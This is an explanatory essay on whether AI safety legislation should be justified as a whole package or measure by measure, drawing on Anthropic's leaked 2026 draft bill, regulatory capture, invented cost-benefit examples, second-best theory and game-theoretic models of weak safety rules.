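# Justifying AI safety regulation as a package or measure by measure when regulated firms shape the rules

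## The two ways of justifying a set of AI safety rules

AI safety laws require the companies that build powerful AI models to guard against severe harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Legislatures usually vote on these requirements as a package, a set of measures that they adopt or reject together. A measure is one separable legal requirement or power, such as a duty to hire an auditor. The duties fall mostly on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, and these companies also help write them. Lawmakers therefore need to know whether every measure in a package must be worth having or only the package as a whole, and whether the answer changes when the regulated firms help draft it.

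Suppose a legislator receives a bill with four parts. Three are duties she thinks useful: large AI companies must publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and admit outside auditors. The fourth is a clause that mainly protects those companies, and the sponsors will not give it up. One adviser tells her that each measure must be justified by its own effects, so the clause should come out unless somebody can defend it without relying on the benefits of the three duties. Another tells her to judge the bill as a whole. If the public will be better off with it than without it, she should vote yes and accept the clause in order to get the duties.

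Something close to this happened in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the draft's duties: safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that independent evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. But the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, from a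 short list of causes, of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended overriding state law as a trade. In return, he wrote in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Congress should get "a nationwide policy that's generally stronger and broader" than the states could achieve separately. That is a package argument, though Cimino also defended the clause on its own merits, saying that common federal standards make sense for disclosure and incident reporting. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also judged the bill as a package, but came out against it. He credited its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, but thought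 that its lax rules for evaluators and its obstacles to blocking a model outweighed them. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the wording on state law, the kind of repair that someone judging the bill measure by measure would ask for.

The choice between the two views matters only when they give different answers, and often they don't. If every measure in a bill does more good than harm, and none undermines another, both support the bill. If the legislator can remove a harmful clause without losing the benefits of the rest, both favor removing it, since that also improves the total. The views disagree when she can't do that, because the clause's sponsors insist on it or because the other measures need it to work. They also disagree about a bill that does more harm than good overall but contains one good measure, which a legislator who looks only at the total would reject along with the rest.

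### The usual measures

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the bills in Congress draw on much the same set of measures.

The most common measure is the published safety plan, in which a developer explains how it will identify and manage the most serious risks from its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around this measure. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell a public authority when something dangerous has happened. Whistleblower protections bar companies from punishing employees who raise an alarm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes both, along with published risk assessments (Center Forward, 2026).

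In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a developer does what its safety plan promises. Legislatures have been slower to accept audits than other measures. Advocates failed to keep mandatory audits in the California and New York laws and succeeded only in Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Penalties, usually fines, enforce the other duties. The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft of June 2026, proposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

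Licensing means that nobody may do something, such as train, release or audit a powerful model, without the government's prior permission. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. Anthropic's draft requires no such licence, and Hashim's complaint about lax rules is largely that evaluators could therefore certify themselves.

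Thresholds determine which developers have all these duties. Some are based on the computing power used to train a model, others on the developer's revenue or spending. SB 53 uses both. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places more requirements on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The choice between them is contentious. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer to regulate by company, for instance according to its yearly spending on AI research. They cite SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which relied on the same 10^26 figure and on a training cost of at least $100 million. They argue that OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could beat many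 frontier models at coding and mathematics. After SB 1047, state legislators also moved toward requiring more transparency from companies above the threshold and imposing less liability on them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower governments, as when Congress overrides the states. Unlike the other measures, it binds other governments. It may spare companies from contradictory rules, but it may also remove the strictest rules they face.

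### Benefits, costs and who bears them

People who say that a measure or a package is worth having usually mean that it has a positive net benefit. Net benefit is total benefits minus total costs, to everyone affected, compared with a stated baseline. Those affected include the companies and their customers as well as the people a safer model might protect from harm. The baseline is what would happen without the package: there might be no law at all, the existing state laws might continue, or Congress might pass a better law later. The choice of baseline affects the conclusions in these disputes more than the participants tend to admit.

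All of these baselines appeared in the dispute over Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, doubted that the draft would make anyone safer even than having no rules at any level of government, though he wrote before he had read the full text. Hashim compared it with existing law, under which he thought a dangerous model might be easier to stop, and with the stronger federal law that it could forestall. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but rated it lower because the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress. Bullock's two judgments are consistent because he measured the draft against a different baseline in each.

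Choosing a baseline also involves a forecast. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that companies are likely to comply everywhere with the strictest common state standard, so three states may in effect regulate the whole country. If so, the public loses more from a clause that overrides those states than their number would suggest. In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what form the coming federal effort would take and thought that the states might move faster. Anyone who now expects stronger federal or state laws soon has to hold a weak bill to a higher standard than they did in October, even if its text is the same.

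A transfer is a gain to one group that is an equal loss to another, so it cancels out when a law's costs and benefits are added up. Suppose a clause costs several small developers $30 million in profits and brings two large ones $30 million more. The net benefit of that shift is zero, and a legislator who looks only at totals will not see it. If customers also pay more for worse products, their loss is a real cost and stays in the total. Fines are also transfers, from the offender to the treasury, and their benefit comes from the violations they deter.

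Someone who objects to the $30 million clause probably thinks it is unfair. A measure is an unfair component if it burdens some people or firms in a way that its safety purpose cannot justify to them. A heavy burden can be fair. For example, a company whose models could help make a weapon has little reason to complain about an expensive audit if the audit reduces that danger. But a small laboratory whose models could not help make one has a good complaint about the same audit, even if the law as a whole saves many lives.

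### Capture, and why industry support is not enough to show it

Critics who think that a clause serves the companies often say that the companies have captured the law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that legislators write without industry influence is a mistake rather than capture, and a good rule that a company lobbied for is not capture either, because the public benefits from it.

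Other definitions of capture require less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, nearly every statute is captured, so the word no longer separates good laws from bad. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) stays closer to ordinary usage, defining capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the process need not be corrupt.

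Under the two-part definition, a company's support for a rule does not by itself show capture, because the rule may not be bad and the support may have had no effect. OpenAI, for example, has endorsed the framework that the three state laws share. It may want one predictable standard, want competitors to do what it already does, or think the rules are sensible. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the companies' technical knowledge. In 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that challengers, as well as market leaders, were asking governments to step in. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some made by companies with an interest in having no rules.

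Under their definition, one must decide that a rule harms the public before calling it captured, so it is circular to argue that a clause is bad because it is captured. People also disagree about what the public interest in AI is (the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals). An observer can, however, establish that the industry influenced a clause without first judging the clause.

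Industry influence can harm the public in opposite directions. In entry-barrier capture, companies add or shape rules to keep rivals out. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI have only this kind of capture in mind, and that the standard example is a licence that established firms can get and newcomers can't. Sincere people may help bring it about. The R Street Institute describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" of an old theory about regulation, in which moral campaigners make the respectable case for a rule and "bootleggers" profit from it.

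A current version of this worry concerns the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that if only a few of these organizations obtain a licence, the wait for an assessment could shut competitors out as surely as a ban. The commentary is partisan, but it reports the safeguards fairly. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organization, and a congressional watchdog would review the market for assessors every year. Capture by this route is possible, but nobody has yet shown that newcomers are suffering or that incumbents designed the bottleneck.

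In weakening capture, companies get the government to remove, delay or soften rules that the public needs. A possible example is the order President Trump signed in June 2026, which asks frontier developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly contained 90-day reviews, which the administration shelved in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against them, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. If this account is right, the industry clearly influenced the order, but this was capture only if a 90-day review would have been worth the delay.

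The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Someone worried about entry barriers will want fewer and lighter duties, at least for small firms, while someone worried that lobbyists weakened the rules will want to restore what they took out.

### Worth, fairness and independence

Much of the argument over AI bills conflates three questions: whether a rule is worth its cost, whether it is fair, and whether the people who made it were independent of the companies it governs. Each question needs different evidence. Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on its effects. Its fairness depends on what justification the legislature could offer the firms and people who carry the burden, and the independence of its makers depends on who drafted the text and under what pressure.

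Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Independent officials can write a rule that backfires. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models companies that build a general AI model and other companies that adapt it for a particular use. It finds that badly formulated minimum requirements on safety spending can lower overall safety, because the builders rely on the effort the law demands of the adapters and do less themselves. This result comes from game theory rather than observation of an actual law, but it does not depend on lobbying. An audit duty may also prevent great harm while treating small laboratories unfairly, or treat all firms fairly and achieve nothing.

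Mowshowitz and Bullock disagree about the clause in Anthropic's draft that makes a model hard to block, but Mowshowitz considers the company's motive and Bullock considers the clause's effects. Mowshowitz took the clause as a sign that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules on anyone. Bullock, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, thought it a weakness in the bill. Yet he could see why someone who takes safety seriously might want it, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut models down. Both may be right, since Anthropic may have wanted the limit for private reasons when there was also a public reason for it. Finding the private reason does not refute the public one, but it does give a legislator cause to look harder, particularly where nobody can measure a clause's effects with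 any confidence. Because effects are so hard to measure, arguments about them often turn into arguments about who wrote the clause.

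## When the total and the parts give different answers

Let S stand for any set of measures and V(S) for its net benefit compared with the baseline. A set with no measures in it changes nothing, so its V is zero. Let P be the package in front of the legislator and m one of the measures in it. She can then apply four different tests:

- The package test: V(P) > 0. The whole bill does better than the baseline.
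- The stand-alone test: V({m}) > 0. The measure would do more good than harm if the legislature adopted nothing else.
- The with-and-without test: V(P) > V(P minus m). The bill does better with the measure than without it.
- The best-feasible test: V(P) ≥ V(Q) for every package Q that the legislature could actually enact. Doing nothing counts as one of these, so a bill that passes is at least no worse than the baseline.

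In the easiest case, every measure has a fixed value that does not depend on what else is in the bill. V(P) is the sum of these values, and removing m lowers the total by m's value, so the stand-alone test and the with-and-without test agree about every measure. A clause worth −5 leaves the public 5 worse off whether the rest of the bill is good or bad, so dropping it always improves the package.

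A bill's overall benefits do not justify a harmful clause if the public could have those benefits without it, though sponsors often argue that they do. To defend the clause, a sponsor must show either that it makes another measure work better (interaction) or that the legislature cannot pass the other measures without it (inseparability). Cimino's case for overriding state law as a trade relies on inseparability. Economists and engineers can study whether two rules interact, but whether a clause is inseparable usually depends on how people will vote, and those who know best may have reasons not to say.

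### An invented bill

The following bill and all its numbers are invented. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year. The bill requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan and hire outside auditors, fines them for violations, and bans training a powerful model without a licence.

| Measure | Benefit alone | Cost | Net benefit alone | Change in the package's total if the measure goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
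| Safety plan | 30 | 10 | +20 | −20 |
| Audits | 10 | 30 | −20 | −55 |
| Penalties | 5 | 10 | −5 | −70 |
| Licence | 10 | 35 | −25 | +25 |

The last column also assumes that audits and penalties together bring a benefit of 90, although separately they bring only 10 and 5. Audits change little if nobody will punish the violations they find, and penalties change little if nobody can find the violations. Economists call such measures complements because each is worth more when the other is in place.

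The whole bill has benefits of 30 + 90 + 10 = 130 and costs of 10 + 30 + 10 + 35 = 85, so it nets +45 and passes the package test. Audits, penalties and the licence all fail the stand-alone test, so a legislator who followed that test would keep only the safety plan and end up with +20. Only the licence fails the with-and-without test, and removing it leaves +70, the highest total that any combination of the four measures can reach. Whether the original bill passes the best-feasible test depends on the politics. If the legislature could enact the other three measures without the licence, the bill fails because +70 was available. If the licence's supporters can block any bill that leaves it out, the original bill passes because the only alternative is no bill at all.

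A legislator who adopts one measure at a time and keeps only those that help can miss a better package. After enacting the safety plan, she finds that adding audits lowers the total from 20 to 0 and that adding penalties lowers it from 20 to 15. She rejects both and never discovers that adding them together would have raised it to 70. Audits would pass the stand-alone test if penalties were already in force alongside the plan. Adding audits would then raise the total by 55, because they would give the penalties something to enforce. People who disagree about whether an audit duty is worth having may simply be assuming that different laws accompany it.

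Neither column of net effects adds up to the package's total. The stand-alone values sum to −30, because they leave out the extra 75 that audits and penalties produce together. The amounts the package would lose without each measure sum to 120, because they include that 75 twice. An advocate can truthfully say the bill would be 55 worse without audits or 70 worse without penalties, but she can't add the two figures.

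The licence also has an effect that the table does not show: by keeping newcomers out, it moves 40 from rivals and customers to the established firms. This transfer cancels out in every V, so it does not affect any of the four tests, and its fairness is a separate question. But it helps explain how such a clause gets into a bill. The public as a whole loses 25 a year, while the established firms collect 40 before paying their share of the cost.

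### Where the with-and-without test misleads

The with-and-without test works very well on this bill, but it fails when two measures do the same job, so it is not enough on its own.

In another invented example, accidents with AI models cause an expected loss of 100 a year, which could be a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a disaster that causes a loss of 10,000. Two independent checks are available, perhaps an outside audit and a government test before release. Each stops 90 percent of the accidents that reach it and costs 12 a year. With no checks, the public bears 100 a year in expected losses. With one check, it bears 10 in losses and 12 in costs, for a total of 22. With both, it bears 1 in losses and 24 in costs, for a total of 25.

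A legislator who starts with both checks sees that removing the audit lowers the burden from 25 to 22, so she concludes that the audit should go. She reaches the same conclusion about the government test. But if she removes both, the burden rises to 100. Two committees that separately look for clauses to cut will each find one, without either making an arithmetic error.

The remedy is to remove one measure and recalculate. Without the audit, the remaining check saves a net 78 a year and is clearly worth keeping. Legislators should also hesitate before removing even one check, because the case against the second depends heavily on how well the first works. The second check prevents 9 of the 10 that the first lets through, which is less than its cost of 12. If each check stopped only 80 percent, the second would prevent 16 and be worth having. It would also be worth having if the 90 percent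 figure were right but there were a one in ten chance that the first check did not work at all, since the second would then prevent about 17 on average. This is a reasonable argument for duplication where there is little experience of how well the checks work. It is weaker if the checks share the same faults, as they would if the auditor and the government ran the same tests.

A legislator who tests measures one at a time, recalculating after each removal, can still keep two that should be dropped together. If audits and penalties in the invented bill together brought a benefit of 37 instead of 90, they would lose 3 a year, because the pair costs 40. Removing only the audits would leave penalties that lose 5, and removing only the penalties would leave audits that lose 20. Both measures would therefore pass the with-and-without test, although the public would gain 3 a year by dropping both.

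The best package always passes the with-and-without test for each measure and each group of measures. A package can pass for each measure individually and still be far from the best, so it is safer to try removing measures in groups as well.

### The theory of second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published an article on a more general version of this problem. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. They showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting all the others is not, in general, the best remaining option. Gradoz (2025) traces the article's history in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* finds the idea earlier, in Pareto's writing on free trade and protection and in Paul Samuelson's 1947 *Foundations of Economic Analysis*.

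The usual illustration is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. An ideal policy would both break up the monopoly and tax the pollution. But if the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do harm, because competing firms would produce more, and so pollute more, than the monopolist did.

In the invented bill, with the joint benefit back at 90, the ideal law contains the safety plan, audits and penalties. Suppose there is no majority for penalties. A legislator who wants to stay as close to the ideal as possible would pass the plan and the audits, for a total of 0, but passing the plan alone would give +20.

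The theory can also justify a measure that looks indefensible. Suppose again that penalties can't pass, but that the authority can withdraw the licence of a developer who fails an audit, and that developers fear this as much as they would have feared fines. The plan, the audits and the licence then bring benefits of 130 at a cost of 75, for a total of +55. The licensing clause, which lowered the original bill's total, now makes the audits work. It still enriches the established firms, and fines would have given a better total of +70, so the case for it depends on fines being truly unavailable.

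Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about markets, but their theorem does not depend on prices or factories. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and extends it to the choice of normative principles. This generality is also a weakness, because almost anyone can appeal to it. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, the theory implies that when two or more conditions fail, repairing one is not certain to help, and adding another failure might. The same work dismisses this as filling "imaginary economic boxes", categories with nothing in the real world to put in them. An older complaint, in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967), is that most of the analysis assumed an idealized world where the policy-maker knows everything.

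These critics are right that the theorem contains no instructions. According to the encyclopedia entry, its effect in a particular case depends on the whole structure of the economy and on how the faults relate to the rest of it. But *Second‐Best Theory*, a review of the theorem's first sixty years, describes how Arnold Harberger's applied welfare economics brought it into the cost–benefit analysis of public programs. For a legislator, the theorem is mostly useful as a warning against assuming that every step toward the ideal law is an improvement, or that removing a bad clause must help. She can't assume that such changes do harm, either. A sponsor who defends a bad clause on these grounds should be able to name the other fault and explain how the clause offsets it.

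### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

A simple game-theoretic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari has this kind of interaction between rules for different companies. It has two firms, the builder of a general-purpose AI model and an adapter that turns it into a product for a particular field, such as medicine or law.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the builder, the adapter or both. The firms then agree how to divide the product's revenue. Next, the builder chooses a level of safety. The adapter sees that level and then raises it, leaves it unchanged or abandons the project, in which case neither firm earns anything. In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises in step with the product's final safety, as if customers paid only for safety. A firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples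 its cost.

Suppose the firms split revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. The adapter then receives half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Each further increase in safety costs it more than the last, and beyond 0.25 the extra cost exceeds the extra revenue it receives. The adapter therefore adds 0.25 whatever level of safety the builder hands over. The builder reasons the same way and also contributes 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

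Now the regulator requires the adapter, and only the adapter, to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already reaches 0.50, but the rule changes what happens if the builder contributes less. Without the rule, if the builder contributed nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the builder's revenue would fall by half. With the rule, the adapter must raise safety to 0.49 itself or leave the business. So the builder contributes nothing. It loses 0.005 in revenue, saves 0.0625 in costs and earns a profit of 0.245. The adapter provides all the safety for a profit of about 0.005, and stays because it would earn nothing by leaving. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

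A fall of 0.01 is small, but a weaker rule would do more damage. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the floor itself, so a floor of 0.38 would cut the product's safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the builder makes more profit by carrying on as before. A floor above 0.50 cannot reduce safety if the product reaches the market, because the law then requires more safety than the firms would have chosen.

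The adapter cannot always protect itself by bargaining for a larger share. In the paper's worked example, the firms learn of the rule and then choose the revenue split that maximizes their joint profit. The builder gets about 88 percent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, the adapter's profit falls to zero, and safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game on a computer, varying the floors and shares, and found rules that backfired under each of the three standard bargaining theories they tried.

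Rules for both firms can do much better. The table still assumes that the firms divide revenue equally. The three rows with a floor on only one firm follow from the paper's formulas, and the other two are worked examples from the paper.

| Minimum safety level | Builder's contribution | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
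| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the builder | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the builder, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With both floors in place, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without any law, even though the law only takes options away from them. Without it, both firms add too little safety, because each pays the whole cost of what it adds but receives only half the revenue from it. They could promise each other to do more, but the builder knows that the adapter moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. A law that binds both makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

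The builder would still prefer a strict rule on the adapter alone, because it earns the most under that law. That rule produces the same final safety as the pair of rules but leaves the adapter with nothing. A legislator who looked only at the safety column would consider the builder's floor unnecessary.

The with-and-without test also shows the value of a rule that seems to do nothing. Alongside the weak floor of 0.49, a second rule could set a floor of 0.25 for the builder, the amount it contributes without any law. This second rule has no effect by itself, but when combined with the first it stops the builder from cutting its contribution, and safety stays at 0.50. A legislator using the stand-alone test would reject the builder's floor as useless, but she would want it if she had to keep the weak rule for adapters.

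In the full model, the firms can also invest in a second quality, performance. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the adapter then backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. That condition can hold when safety work makes performance cheaper or somewhat more expensive. The result that both firms can gain also requires that safety work not make performance much cheaper, because the market may then already reward the two together well enough. A law that covers both firms can also backfire if the builder's floor is too low, but one that covers only the builder never does. Most duties in the state frontier laws fall on builders, so the warning applies mainly to legislators who would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models.

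### Which assumptions produce the result

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion with a more recent model. In it, one provider sells access to its AI model to several rival firms. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. Only the firms lose money from accidents, but the provider invests in safety because it can get a higher fee for a safer AI model.

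In this model, a minimum safety level for downstream firms has no effect if it is below what they would reach anyway. A higher minimum raises safety and never leads the provider to invest less than before, while a minimum for the provider never reduces the combined investment. Very strict rules may cause firms to refuse to use the provider's AI model or cause the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and to its not explicitly modeling competition and bargaining. The formulas show why the costs matter. Laufer's adapter always adds the same amount, so the final product gets worse when the builder does less, and the law then forces the adapter to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms pay a constant price for each additional piece of safety data, and each piece helps less than the one before, so they top up whatever the provider gives them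 until they reach their own target. A legal minimum below that target never affects them, even if the provider does nothing, so it gives the provider no new reason to do nothing.

Neither paper measures which description fits actual AI companies, and both leave out much that matters for severe harms. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity to which the adapter can only add, though they acknowledge research finding that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. Their proofs also cover only one adapter, with no competitors. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, studying smaller errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The two papers give reason to ask whether a rule for one set of companies will lead another set to relax its safety efforts, but they don't support a general presumption that weak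 rules are worse than none.

### Too many combinations

To be certain of finding the best package, a legislator would have to estimate V for every combination of measures. Four measures form 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and each additional measure doubles the number. Twenty measures, which is not many for a serious AI bill, form 1,048,576. At one hour per combination, estimating V for all of them would take one analyst about 120 years of continuous work.

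The stand-alone test needs only 20 estimates, one per measure, which is part of the appeal of official instructions to analyze provisions separately. Those estimates are enough if the measures' effects add up. Otherwise, the analyst can examine all 190 pairs, or only those where somebody can explain how one measure changes the effect of the other, as fines change the effect of audits. She will miss some interactions among three or more measures. If someone defends a clause that shows a net loss by appealing to such an interaction, it is fair to ask which measures it involves, so that she can estimate the bill with and without that group.

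## How agencies and courts judge measures separately or together

Since 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' regulations, has told US federal agencies how to analyze rules with several distinct provisions. Under Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on estimating a regulation's effects, an agency should analyze the benefits and costs of each provision separately. If one provision changes the effects of another, the agency should still examine them one at a time, by estimating the rule's net benefits with and without each one.

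OMB concedes in the circular that nobody can analyze every combination when a rule has many provisions and most of them interact. Agencies may use their judgment to pick the most important ones, but they should list the alternatives they considered. If an agency had written the invented bill with the licensing clause as a regulation, it should have reported that the clause made the total 25 worse.

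Agencies should also compare each version of a rule with the next less strict one. In a hypothetical example, yearly audits bring benefits of 50 and cost 20, while quarterly audits bring benefits of 55 and cost 40. Quarterly audits still have a net benefit of 15 compared with no audits, but moving from yearly to quarterly audits adds 20 in costs and only 5 in benefits.

Reporting that a provision fails is different from having to remove it. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 lets an agency adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, which is roughly the package test. Under the order, agencies should also choose the approach with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires another, which is closer to the best-feasible test. A rule containing the licence would meet the first standard but not the second. The Transportation Department's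 procedural rule of April 2026 also applies to whole rulemakings. According to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), the department must explain why a rule's benefits outweigh its costs, or why the rule is warranted even though they do not.

OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023 but restored it in early 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* and Dudley report, so the 2003 version is in force in 2026. The change matters most for harms far in the future. The 2023 version discounted future benefits at 2 percent a year, while the 2003 version calls for estimates at 3 and 7 percent. A hypothetical benefit of $1 billion in 30 years is worth about $552 million today at 2 percent but only $131 million at 7 percent. Agencies must also describe separately who gains and who loses, so a transfer from small developers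 to large ones should appear next to the total, even though it cancels out in the total itself.

The circular is harder to apply to benefits that nobody can price. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health benefits of cleaner air, although it would still count emission reductions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that this does not repeal any air standard, because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards by other criteria. But an analyst who has costs in dollars and benefits in tons can't calculate the net benefit of either a single provision or the whole rule.

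For such cases, the 2003 circular suggests asking how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. In the invented example of the two safety checks, a check cost $12 million a year and the disaster it guarded against would cost $10 billion. With no other check in place, it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.12 percentage points. Experts may disagree about whether it does, but they have a specific threshold to debate.

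None of this binds Congress or a state legislature, which can adopt an audit duty without any such analysis, but it would apply to major rules the Commerce Department wrote under a law such as the FRONTIER Act. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, regards the barriers to carrying out good analysis as a serious problem even for agencies, whatever the guidance says.

### What counts as one rule

An agency that must justify each rule can change the result by choosing which provisions to put in it. Nou and Stiglitz (2019), in *Regulatory Bundling*, describe how agencies combine provisions they could have issued separately and split others they could have issued together. In their example, a reporting requirement would bring $1 million in benefits at a cost of $5 million, so it would fail a cost-benefit test on its own. A limit on air pollution would bring $100 million in benefits at a cost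 of $50 million. If the agency puts both into one rule, the benefits are $101 million and the costs are $55 million, so the rule passes.

The public would be $4 million better off with the pollution limit alone. A reviewer would see this from a with-and-without comparison, but not from the combined figures alone.

Splitting can help an agency too. Rules with an expected effect of $100 million a year or more receive closer scrutiny from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations. An agency can divide a $150 million rule into two $75 million rules and stay below the threshold. A former OIRA official quoted by Nou and Stiglitz said he had often seen agencies attempt this. OIRA has sometimes responded by recombining the pieces, and it once had an informal agreement with the EPA to review rules costing more than $25 million.

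Agencies also have ordinary reasons to combine provisions. Each new rule needs its own paperwork, and companies may prefer to invest in compliance once. A combined rule also lets offices that disagree trade one provision for another. Nou and Stiglitz note that lobbyists with a brief chance to influence the drafters can also use it to win several favors at once. Bundling is therefore weak evidence of an agency's motives.

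Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule only as a whole, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one. An agency that fears this might move a controversial provision into a separate rule to protect the rest. Or it might combine the provision with popular ones, so that Congress could not cancel it without canceling them too.

Nou and Stiglitz measured how common bundling is by counting the subjects that agencies must list, using a standard vocabulary, for each rule. They examined about 19,000 proposed and 41,000 final rules from 2000 to 2017. Between the first and last two years of the period, the average rose from 4.03 to about 4.8 subjects in proposed rules and from 4.4 to 4.9 in final ones. About half the increase came from changes in which agencies were issuing rules. Agencies subject to OIRA review listed about one more subject per final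 rule than the independent agencies, which were then exempt. Of the rules whose proposed and final versions Nou and Stiglitz could match, a quarter gained subjects after public comment and 6 percent lost some.

These figures show that rules cover more subjects than they used to, but not how many weak provisions pass because they are bundled with strong ones. The number of subjects is only a rough measure of the number of provisions. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, a major climate regulation, listed 5 subjects, while a rule on waste from dye and pigment production listed 26. The independent agencies also differ from the others in their laws and duties, as well as in who reviews their rules.

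### Budgets for regulation

In 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to find two existing regulations to repeal for every significant new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules, after savings from repeals, at or below zero. His order of January 2025 raised the number to ten and required a total well below zero. These orders create a regulatory budget, which limits the overall burden on the economy regardless of whether a particular measure is worth having.

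In a hypothetical example, a new incident-reporting rule costs $10 million a year and brings $40 million in benefits. To make room for it, an agency repeals ten old rules that together cost $10 million and bring $60 million in benefits. The exchange satisfies the budget because total costs have not risen. But the public gains $30 million net from the new rule and loses $50 million net from the repeals, leaving it $20 million worse off. If the old rules had brought only $5 million in benefits, the same exchange would have left the public $35 million better off.

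There is still a reasonable argument for a regulatory budget. Agencies review each new rule more carefully than the thousands already in force, and ten small duties can together burden a company in a way that analyzing each duty separately doesn't show. A cap on regulatory costs forces officials to look for old rules that no longer do any good. But it ignores benefits, so it works well only if officials can find enough bad rules to repeal.

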